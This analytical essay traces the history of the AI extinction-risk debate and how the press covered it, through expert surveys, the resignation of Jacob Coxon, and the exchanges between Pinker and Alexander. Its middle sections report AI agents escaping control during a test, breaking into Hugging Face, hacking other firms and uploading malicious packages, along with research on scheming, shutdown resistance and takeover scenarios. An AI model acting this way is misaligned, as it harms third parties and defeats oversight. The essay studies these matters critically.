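The advice to admit doubt suits AI risk better because so much about the risk is uncertain. But the BBC's readers saw uncertainty about figures that statisticians had measured, whereas experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are judgments, and they range from almost zero to near certainty. A researcher who gives only a personal estimate hides that disagreement, and giving the whole range tells readers little unless they also learn why the experts differ.

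## How AI risk researchers went from outsiders to disputed experts

Eliezer Yudkowsky was twenty, with no degree and no university post, when he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. At first he wanted to speed up the arrival of machines smarter than people. He then decided that such machines would probably be disastrous unless somebody worked out in advance how to give them the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem. In 2003 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, illustrated the worry with an imaginary machine that is asked to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts, opened in 2009, and much of the early work on AI risk appeared there instead of in journals.

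Most AI scientists took little notice of AI risk researchers. In 2009 their main American society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, asked a panel to consider the long-term future, and the panel reported general scepticism that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's work on neural networks, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The AI professor David Krueger recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics thought the field "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, describes people's suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

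Ng's comparison was about timing, since Mars might one day be overpopulated. It was a fair reason to work on something else in 2015, but it became weaker as AI improved. Saphra describes a suspicion of the people themselves, which improvements in AI would not remove.

### The critic who became the funder

The most useful early criticism came from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which advises donors on which charities do the most good. In May 2012 he published a long post on LessWrong, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, explaining why he would not recommend donating to the institute.

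Karnofsky had three main objections to the institute's argument. First, the institute hoped to specify a goal so carefully that a machine could pursue it without limit and do no harm. Karnofsky thought such a machine would be extremely dangerous even if the theory behind it looked right, because one undetected mistake could be fatal. Second, he thought the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. He saw no reason why a far more intelligent program could not work the same way. Third, the institute's scenario needed many separate assumptions to be true. If five independent steps are each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all five happen is only about one in three.

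He was harsher about the organisation, saying that few well-regarded people endorsed it, that it had produced nothing that would show whether its ideas worked, and that its staff seemed to think they were unusually rational without the achievements to prove it.

LessWrong's readers voted the post one of the most popular on the site. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, accepted much of the criticism of the organisation and listed the changes he was making. In a separate reply about tools, Yudkowsky argued that a program that makes plans for people must already contain some standard for judging plans, and that people cannot check a plan they are not clever enough to understand. In 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and concentrated on technical research.

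Karnofsky also changed his mind. By 2016 he had explained publicly why he thought the danger was serious, and Open Philanthropy, the funder he led, had made it a priority. It gave MIRI $500,000 that year despite strong reservations about MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which it also funds. Both sides learned something from the exchange, which rarely happened in the cases from evolution and climate science. But the exchange also turned an influential outsider into a major funder of the field, and researchers who depend on a funder's money are less free to argue with it than MIRI was in 2012.

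Karnofsky hoped companies could avoid building AI agents that act on their own, but they have since built and sold them because customers want work done, not just planned. His objection about piled-up assumptions has held up better. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, was making a version of it in September 2026.

### Famous names

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the argument at book length for people who had never heard of LessWrong. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it, and in the same year the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. None of the three did AI research. The sociologist Vassilis Galanos studied such people in *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), which covers 2014 to 2018 and calls them "prestigious commentators". Galanos argues that they extended the authority they had earned in other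 fields to AI, and that this helped their warnings reach the public and policymakers.

Outsiders lent their standing to the people raising the alarm about AI, whereas in the climate dispute physicists and economists from outside the field had mostly supported the doubters. AI scientists could reply, with some justification, that a cosmologist wasn't qualified to judge machine learning. That reply became less convincing as AI specialists joined those raising the alarm. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, opened a centre for AI safety at Berkeley in 2016. Hinton, who had thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger.

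The extinction statement that Hinton signed that month gives no probability, date or account of how the extinction would happen. Someone could sign it whether they put the risk at 1 per cent or 90. This made it easy to collect eminent signatories but limits what can be concluded from their support. AI risk researchers needed their list of names, whereas biologists were secure enough to treat their own as a joke.

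Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed too. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reported that Marcus did not sign, although he had signed a letter in March calling for a pause in AI development. He asked why anyone who really believed in the danger was working on the technology.

### A field with its own institutions

By then AI risk researchers had built much of what a university department provides. Ahmed and colleagues, who noted in 2024 how much the community relies on trust and reputation, describe how a student might move through it. The student reads *Superintelligence* in a campus club, takes advice from the community's careers service, joins a company that builds language models and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. Forecasts and prize competitions also spread these ideas. In 2022 a fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire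 Sam Bankman-Fried offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could greatly change its estimates about AI, but his exchange collapsed before the fund could pay. Few fields have offered critics so much money, although the fund chose the question they had to answer.

Both sides used boundary-work. Academics kept AI risk researchers out by calling them a fringe or a religion, while AI risk researchers dismissed accomplished AI scientists as the "wrong experts" and built a world in which those scientists' approval hardly mattered. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual places: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

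Transformer reports several drawbacks of this. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers from the safety community rediscover existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for one kind of research into models' inner workings "misguided", and blames the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and a few grantmakers. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on "scheming" AI models with the attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, in which devoted researchers saw more in the animals' signs than was there. It points out that a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected dangerous AI wrote most of the papers that found scheming. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

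Members of the community mostly defend these habits as a way to save time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Alex Altair, an independent researcher, finds it much easier to hire someone he knows than to vet a stranger. Others point out that machine learning as a whole has largely moved from journals to papers posted online before review.

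Speed is a good reason not to wait for a journal, but it doesn't justify reading only one's friends, because a sceptical stranger can reply to an online paper within a day. Reading so narrowly also affects how much outsiders can learn from the field's checks on AI companies. One of the most important checks is METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its founder and several of its researchers came from the companies it examines. They need that experience to do the work well, but it makes METR less independent than its non-profit status suggests.

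### Asking the experts

Statements signed by eminent people who are worried do not show how many of their colleagues disagree. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to find out in 2016 by writing to 193 AAAI fellows, whom the society elects for their achievements. Eighty replied. Etzioni gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when it would arrive. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose ten to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and said that 92.5 per cent thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. MIT Technology Review published the result as *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016).

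The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but treated the answers as evidence about whether it would be dangerous. A fellow who expected it in thirty years and thought it would probably kill everyone would have chosen the same answer as one who expected it in three hundred years and looked forward to it. In an earlier survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller that did ask about danger, more than half of respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machines would turn out badly or catastrophically.

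Dafoe and Russell were right that the headline did not follow from the answers. But Etzioni had a good objection to the earlier survey, which had recruited some of its respondents at conferences for people already interested in human-level AI. His own survey had a better sample, though the earlier one had asked a better question.

AI Impacts, a research group with roots in the AI risk community, has since asked large samples of people who publish at the leading AI conferences about the danger. Respondents gave probabilities, adding up to 100 per cent, for five possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

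| Survey | Who replied | Response rate | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 AAAI fellows | 41% | 92.5% expected superintelligence in more than 25 years or never |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 conference authors | 21% | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome: 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 conference authors | 17% | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome: 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors | 15% | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome: 5% |
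| Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts | about 10% | 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |

Katja Grace and colleagues asked about extinction in several other ways in the 2023 survey, which they reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or something about as bad. But about two-thirds thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one.

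The survey is good evidence that many AI scientists do not dismiss the danger from AI, but its estimates are too inconsistent to be good evidence of how large that danger is. When asked for the chance that future AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, the median respondent said 5 per cent. Another group was asked for the chance that this would happen because people could not control the AI, and the median answer was 10 per cent. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. The forecasts of dates were even less consistent. Respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect them to be able to do every job until 2116, though the two events are nearly the same.

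*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey by Severin Field, who emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from one large conference, and received 111 responses. Of those who responded, 77 per cent (78 in the paper's abstract) agreed with the mild statement that technical researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both. These views are consistent, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but a headline that gave only the first figure would leave out this overlap.

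The answers fell into two clusters. People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals also tended to think that people could simply switch it off and that the risks were overstated. Those in the other cluster expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Karnofsky drew this distinction in 2012, and it still divides experts.

Field attributes some of the doubt to unfamiliarity with ideas such as instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off. Twenty-one per cent of participants said they knew the term well or fairly well, and others had at least heard of it, so the abstract is wrong to say that only 21 per cent had heard of it. Participants who knew the term better tended to agree less that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation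 in their answers. Some of that correlation may come from the handful of safety researchers in the sample, who knew the term and were worried. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts to read, three of them about the dangers of technology, and none clearly changed participants' views. A few pages are a weak test, but the texts would probably have had a clearer effect if ignorance were the main cause of doubt.

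### Jacob Coxon and the press

Both surveys came before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped its control during a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts on X. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed in a post and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. The post had 37 million views within about two days.

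Researchers had resigned over safety before, but had attracted far less attention. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which he argues the Hugging Face break-in and AI's results in mathematics had since dried out. He argues that the most extreme views then spread furthest because "fear sells". Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon on television on 9 September, and accounts of what Coxon said differed. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) presented him as saying that nobody needed to worry about AI wiping out the world yet, while Marcus heard a warning that the human species might be gone in five years.

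Marcus replied the next day in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He first defended Coxon against false stories about his career, pointing out that Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. This made Coxon a good source on what people there believe, but not on how wars are fought or how societies survive disasters, and Marcus complained that the media too rarely make that distinction. He conceded that superintelligent machines would presumably arrive one day, but argued that even if they wanted to take over, somebody still has to explain how they would kill every human being. He thought the best attempt so far, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was weak on this point.

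AI risk researchers often answer that a novice who cannot predict a chess champion's moves can still predict who will win. That is a good reason to expect people to lose a contest with a much more intelligent opponent, but a weaker reason to expect extinction, since machines could take control and leave many people alive. Marcus's objection therefore counts more against the claim that everyone will die than against the claim that people could lose control. He also warns that AI will lead to deaths and that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves, as Moriarty (2026) reported in October in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

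Other critics thought the press had given Coxon far too much credit. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) accused reporters of repeating his claims with "zero evidence". Jones (2026) complained in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published on a campaign website, that journalists repeat round numbers about extinction and seldom ask where they come from. The conservative media-watch site NewsBusters agreed, and in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, Bonilla (2026) praised CBS for letting viewers decide for themselves. Bode and Bonilla have opposite politics, but both suspected that fear of AI would help big AI companies get regulations that suited them.

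Coxon made nearly the opposite complaint. He wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit their fear in private, so the public had been hearing too little of it. Futrelle (2026) went further in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, a headline that takes "deniers" from the climate dispute and implies that doubters no longer deserve a hearing. Field had also compared the two disputes, warning that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic and pointing out that scepticism about climate science had delayed policy.

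Much of this was boundary-work. Bode mocked Coxon for having spent only four months at Anthropic, without mentioning Coxon's two years at OpenAI. He also criticized Coxon for a television interview in which Coxon praised President Trump's deal-making and agreed that "global warming doomsday scenarios were overplayed". Hamilton had attacked the phrenologists in the same way, by arguing that people who misjudge one thing have probably misjudged another. The science writer Philip Ball tried to exclude insiders altogether, arguing in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. Yampolskiy considered AI scientists unreliable if they had not worked on safety. Applying both criteria would exclude almost everyone.

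In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball also called AI extinction a story imposed by the industry. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom were telling that story years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, when most of the field thought it embarrassing, though companies may well find it useful now.

### Is it false balance?

A charge of false balance is fair only when the dispute is about a fact, someone knows how expert opinion is divided, and the experts reached their views independently. Whether AI coverage meets these conditions depends on the claim being reported.

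Some claims clearly meet them. AI models sometimes break rules, deceive people and get into systems they have no permission to enter, both in tests and outside them. This is a question of fact, with evidence from several sources. According to Futrelle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all admitted that their agents had hacked other companies, though they had commercial reasons to keep this quiet. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a code library that programmers across the industry use. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been there but called their actions "benign". On 17 September it announced six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). Neither Marcus nor Bode disputes that such things happen. A programme that gave half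 its time to someone who denied it would mislead viewers, much as the BBC did when it invited people to dispute the existence of man-made warming.

The meaning of the incidents is less clear. Ajeya Cotra, who helped METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". METR reported in August 2026 that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Both statements can be true, because a machine can be dangerous without being hostile, but nobody has a way to measure how close an incident came to a takeover. It would be fair for a reporter to quote Cotra and a sceptic equally.

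The claim that AI will probably kill everyone within a few years is also factual, but it is a forecast, and the BBC's guidance sensibly treated forecasts as more open to argument than present facts. Surveys suggest that most AI scientists do not believe it. Their median estimate in 2023 was 5 per cent, which is far below "probably" but still shows some concern, and they are much more divided than climate scientists. A reporter who sets a worried expert against a doubtful one therefore gives viewers a roughly accurate picture. It would mislead viewers to present Marcus as a lone crank. The same is true of Hubinger, since more than a third of the authors surveyed gave a chance of 10 per cent or higher, though few of them were thinking of the next few years.

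Independence is the hardest condition to satisfy. Coxon, Hubinger and the colleagues whose fears Coxon described belong to two companies that hire from the same circles. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, alleges that Coxon already belonged to an organised movement before joining either company, and that the movement planned the publicity. If so, his alarm is weaker evidence of what someone learns from working inside an AI company, though it may still be justified. The critics are not obviously more independent, and several repeat the same explanation, that the fear is a form of advertising. This is less of a problem for a survey of thousands of authors than for a list of signatures or a week of television guests. But 85 per cent of the people AI Impacts approached in 2023 did not answer, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing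 to reply.

None of this covers what governments should do. Marcus dismisses the forecast of extinction by 2030 and still wants more regulation.

Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained more simply that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers". Reporters could easily have supplied some by explaining that Hubinger's figure was a personal judgment, well above what the typical AI scientist had said in surveys. They could also have asked both Hubinger and Marcus how machines that nobody could control would kill everyone, and let viewers compare the replies.

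## Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander: a challenge to debate

On 20 September 2026, eleven days after Coxon's television interview, the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI, with money on the result. Alexander is a psychiatrist whose blogs, *Slate Star Codex* and now *Astral Codex Ten*, have many readers among AI risk researchers. He also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast with one ending in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone. Pinker, a Harvard professor known for his books on language and the mind, had doubted such scenarios in print since *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Neither man is a machine-learning researcher, though Pinker's field is fairly close, since psychologists have argued for over a century about what intelligence is.

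Alexander was angry about posts in which, he said, Pinker had mocked people who fear AI or passed on others' mockery. Pinker replied six days later in the magazine *Quillette* with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), in which he called staged debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He wrote that they reduce a complicated question to a yes or no, reward put-downs, make people want to dominate each other, and depend on who is in the audience. He had taken part in only one, and although his side won, he did not think anyone had learned much. He also thought bets should be about predictions someone can check, not about how an audience will vote.

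On 6 October, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said that finding it had not been his aim. He thought Pinker's writing on AI was "dishonorable" and had wanted to read it back to him on stage and watch him squirm.

### Refusing from the other side

Creationists challenged biologists to debate evolution, and the biologists refused. Similarly, Alexander, who belongs to a movement that academics had long called fringe, challenged Pinker, a celebrated professor, and Pinker declined. But Pinker did not say that appearing would give Alexander undeserved standing. That argument works only when the question is settled, and the danger from AI is still disputed. Far fewer than half of biologists doubt evolution, but *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who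 had presented papers at large AI conferences, in which more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

Pinker's reasons were about the format, so they apply no matter who gives them. Gould had said much the same about debating creationists. AI risk researchers who think Gould was right should accept the argument from Pinker too, and can use it when a critic challenges them to a debate. The argument only justifies refusing a live debate, and someone who has publicly called other people's fears preposterous still owes them a reply. Pinker gave one in his letter and a far longer one in November. He had answered critics in writing before, for instance in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), published on Why Evolution Is True.

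Alexander wanted something closer to Behe's cross-examination at Dover than to a debate, where Pinker could have answered with a joke and moved on.

### What the Munk Debate audience voted on

The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, had already held a debate on AI risk. On 22 June 2023 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal. About 40 minutes of discussion and closing statements followed.

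Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion, 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. Afterwards the organisers first reported 61 to 39, then corrected this to 64 to 36. The side that gains votes wins a Munk Debate, so Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists LeCun and Mitchell as the winners by a three-point swing, although almost two-thirds of voters still disagreed with them.

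Even the swing may not be real. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that the voting system broke down at the end and the audience had to vote later by email. It is unknown how many did. If nobody had changed their mind, but 80 per cent of the motion's supporters and 91 per cent of its opponents had answered the email, the result would still have been 64 to 36. The organisers said in their notice (Munk Debates, 2023) that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions, but the swing would have been the same if 20 per cent had moved one way and 17 per cent the other.

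The votes against the motion also combined two quite different objections. LeCun thought that machines smarter than people were possible and that engineers would keep them under control. Mitchell thought they were a long way off and that talk of extinction distracted from present harms. Listeners persuaded by LeCun would disagree with those persuaded by Mitchell about what to expect, but both groups would vote against the motion, so we can learn very little from the result about which arguments were good.

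Von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark and had expected them to win easily, posted a table on LessWrong of the speakers' positions. Bengio commented that the table was wrong to give his probability of catastrophe as 10 to 50 per cent. That figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a research workshop. Von Wendt corrected the table.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

Pinker's main objection to forecasts of superintelligence is that they treat intelligence as a substance that a machine can have more and more of. He made it in a June 2022 exchange with Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing who was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on AI safety. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson reprints Pinker's definition of intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Pinker argued that a strategy that is clever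 under one set of basketball rules is stupid under another, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected engineers to build "better and better gadgets" rather than one machine that could solve everything.

Aaronson replied with a thought experiment in which a computer simulates Albert Einstein's brain and runs it a thousand times faster. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, it would find special relativity within hours. With thousands of copies, and simulations of other geniuses, the machines would soon do most of the world's important thinking. Aaronson could not define superintelligence, but he thought anyone would call this an example of it.

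Pinker first argued that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster hardly helps. Aaronson pointed out that the simulated Einstein would have Einstein's gift for knowing where to look as well as the extra speed. Pinker's second answer, that scientists learn from experiments, was better. Faster thinking doesn't shorten a clinical trial. If a drug needs ten years of work and eight of them are trials, a machine that thinks instantly saves only two years. Aaronson had already accepted that his Einstein would have to wait for experimental results. The delay matters less in mathematics or software, where a machine can check most of its work by computation.

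Pinker and Aaronson debated again in July. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the statistic that summarises this *g*. Pinker defends research on *g*, so the writer Sarah Constantin asked why it could not keep rising beyond the human range. In Aaronson's post *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compares *g* to a magazine's overall rating for cars. A car with a powerful engine often has a good sound system too, he argues, but nobody learns how engines work from the rating or designs a supercar by extending it. He adds that simple programs have been beating people at parts of IQ tests since the 1970s.

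Pinker also said that by calling superintelligence "incoherent" he had meant that nobody could build it, just as nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. Aaronson had understood him to mean that the word had no meaning. The clarification narrowed the disagreement to a question about engineering. Aaronson had a good argument that the human brain is unlikely to be the best thinking device that physics allows, because the size of the birth canal and the body's supply of energy have limited it. Pinker answered that nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners are physically possible too. Nobody builds them, because they would be very difficult to make and not much use.

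Alexander made a simpler argument in 2026. He wrote that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that there is no good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. He added that researchers have found something like *g* in rats and primates, and that the AI models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training.

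The correlation across AI models is weaker evidence than it looks. Newer models have usually had more computing power and more data, so they would improve at many things at once even if each depended on a separate mechanism. But Alexander's argument doesn't require intelligence to be one thing. People did not need to be omniscient to decide what happens to chimpanzees. If machines became better than people at research, persuasion, planning and breaking into computers, it would hardly matter whether those skills came from one ability or forty. Pinker's argument rules out a machine that knows everything, but few AI risk researchers base their case on such a machine.

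### How Pinker's predictions fared

Alexander accused Pinker of deciding, with each new generation of GPT, that AI was unlikely to become any more intelligent. He said Pinker first made this mistake in 2019, when GPT-2 was the current model, and repeated it in 2022 and 2023.

In 2022 Pinker and Alexander disagreed about whether larger models would stop making the blunders of smaller ones. Marcus had caught GPT-2 and GPT-3 failing at sums such as adding one trophy to two, and Alexander expected larger models to get these right. "Perhaps, though I doubt it," Pinker wrote, because he thought the models lacked any representation of the world and that enormous amounts of text could at best make up for it. Pinker's doubt was misplaced. GPT-4 could add the trophies, and by September 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He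 had hedged a little by adding that even success would not prove that such models were approaching general intelligence. Since 2022, AI companies have also improved their models in ways other than enlarging them, for instance by training them through trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so this progress does not settle whether size alone would have been enough.

The February 2023 statement comes from a Harvard Gazette interview, *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023). Pinker had asked ChatGPT whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., was alive at noon, and it replied that nobody had specified this. Alexander quotes him as saying of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially"; the sentence continues, "but it will improve." Pinker also expected human feedback to make blunders rarer but never eliminate them.

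So Alexander was wrong to say that Pinker expected AI to stand still, though Pinker was wrong about how fast it would improve. The length of the software tasks that models can complete, METR's best-known measure, has grown roughly exponentially since 2023. In the same interview, Pinker also predicted that machines will probably always beat people at some things and not at others. That has been true so far, though people are now better at far fewer things.

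Pinker also revised his views in response to what he saw. In June 2022 he wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 for legal briefs except to show how well it could fake one, but in an interview eight months later he suggested that a language model might draft a will. A denier would have found it harder to change position in this way. In the same interview, however, he again called artificial general intelligence "incoherent", without repeating the clarification that Aaronson had prompted.

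### Paperclips and percentages

Being wrong about the speed of progress does not make Pinker wrong about extinction, because the argument for extinction requires further steps. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprints a passage in which he complained that people who fear AI start from a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another". Karnofsky made the same complaint about MIRI in 2012.

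Pinker's favourite example is Bostrom's paperclip machine, and in September he named it first among the scenarios he still considers preposterous. In 2022 he argued that nobody would give a powerful system a single crude goal such as "cure cancer" and let it ignore everything else. He also saw no reason why a tool should develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". The objection to crude goals has some force against the story as Bostrom told it. The point about domination doesn't address the usual argument, instrumental convergence, which doesn't assume that an AI would have such a lust.

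By November the two were also arguing about whether machines could do without people. The literary scholar Hollis Robbins scored the exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026). Robbins reports Pinker's view that AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity is a kind of insurance. Alexander expects people to hand over control of such things willingly. Pinker's insurance lasts only as long as people keep that control, and companies under pressure to cut costs may have good reason to give it up.

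Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at one in five in one post and one in three in another. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points". He is right that they are unlike a doctor's estimate of the chance of surviving an operation, which is based on many earlier patients. There are no earlier extinctions by AI to base an estimate on, and Alexander's own figure varies.

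Putting a number on an opinion makes it easier to compare with someone else's. Aaronson noticed in 2022 that Marcus and Alexander sounded far apart, yet gave fairly similar probabilities for what AI would do by 2030. Pinker's own forecasts were vaguer because they left numbers out. He wrote that year that AI was "years if not decades away" from driving better than people, and almost any outcome would fit that. If he had said 20 per cent instead of "perhaps, though I doubt it", Alexander would have had less room to exaggerate.

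In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) got a date wrong in a way that helped his case. He quoted the ending of *AI 2027* in which the AI kills people, then remarked that 2027 was about six weeks away and was the authors' most likely year. In that passage, the killing happens in mid-2030. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to become capable enough to start such a chain of events.

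Pinker also argues that warnings of doom are themselves harmful. *A Detailed Critique of One Section*, a reply to *Enlightenment Now* on LessWrong, quotes his evidence, a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that people must therefore focus on looking after themselves and those they love. The critic answered that some writers on catastrophe do take care to offer hope. A bigger problem is that the survey cannot show whether warnings made people give up or whether gloomy people believe warnings more readily. If warnings did make people give up, AI risk researchers have a reason to choose their words carefully, but this doesn't change how large the danger is.

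### What the letters achieved

The letters showed more agreement than the challenge had suggested. Robbins noticed that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and that neither wants a ban. In November Pinker also signed a public statement calling Anthropic unsafe, alongside people who fear extinction. But Pinker and Alexander agree less than it appears. Pinker's safeguards include making companies pay for the harm they cause. Alexander wants limits on computing power, and if research cannot make superhuman machines safe, he sees a permanent ban on them as the only other option.

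Pinker apologised for any accidental offence and said that he attacked ideas, not people. But in the 2023 passage he had accused people who worry about AI of "a bad epistemic habit" and said that many of them belonged to the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Alexander belongs to the rationalist community and could fairly take this personally, even if Pinker never insulted him by name.

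Pinker and Alexander then added new insults in their letters. Alexander had called Pinker's writing dishonourable, and Pinker headed the first part of his November reply with Alexander's taunt, "Really? Really?" They also began to quarrel about whether AI systems can suffer, with remarks that don't help determine whether AI could cause human extinction. According to Robbins, Pinker called concern about AI suffering "depraved", while Alexander compared doubters to the surgeons who once operated on babies without anaesthetic.

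Debating in writing gave both men room for evidence, as Scott had hoped it would for biologists, and let readers look up the rest of a sentence that Alexander had cut in half. But few people will check quotations in an article that *Quillette* lists as a 52-minute read. Robbins thought the public would see only "a frightened man and a calm man". Nobody has measured what readers took from the exchange. But the writer Richard Hanania says in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* that emails with Pinker and talks with the economist Robin Hanson, another doubter, had shifted his views "quite a bit".

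Hanania's correspondence began with an article about whether extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, and Aaronson's began with an essay Pinker had offered him. Within two rounds, Aaronson got Pinker to explain what he meant by "incoherent." Neither had accused the other of anything, so they could spend those rounds on the question.

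## The AI 2027 forecast and the critics who examined its model

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published a statistical model with *AI 2027*, the scenario that Pinker misdated, and put the code online. In the scenario, a company called OpenBrain builds a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, only faster and more cheaply. The AI then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence follows within months. The scenario has two endings, and people slow down in time in only one of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research group.

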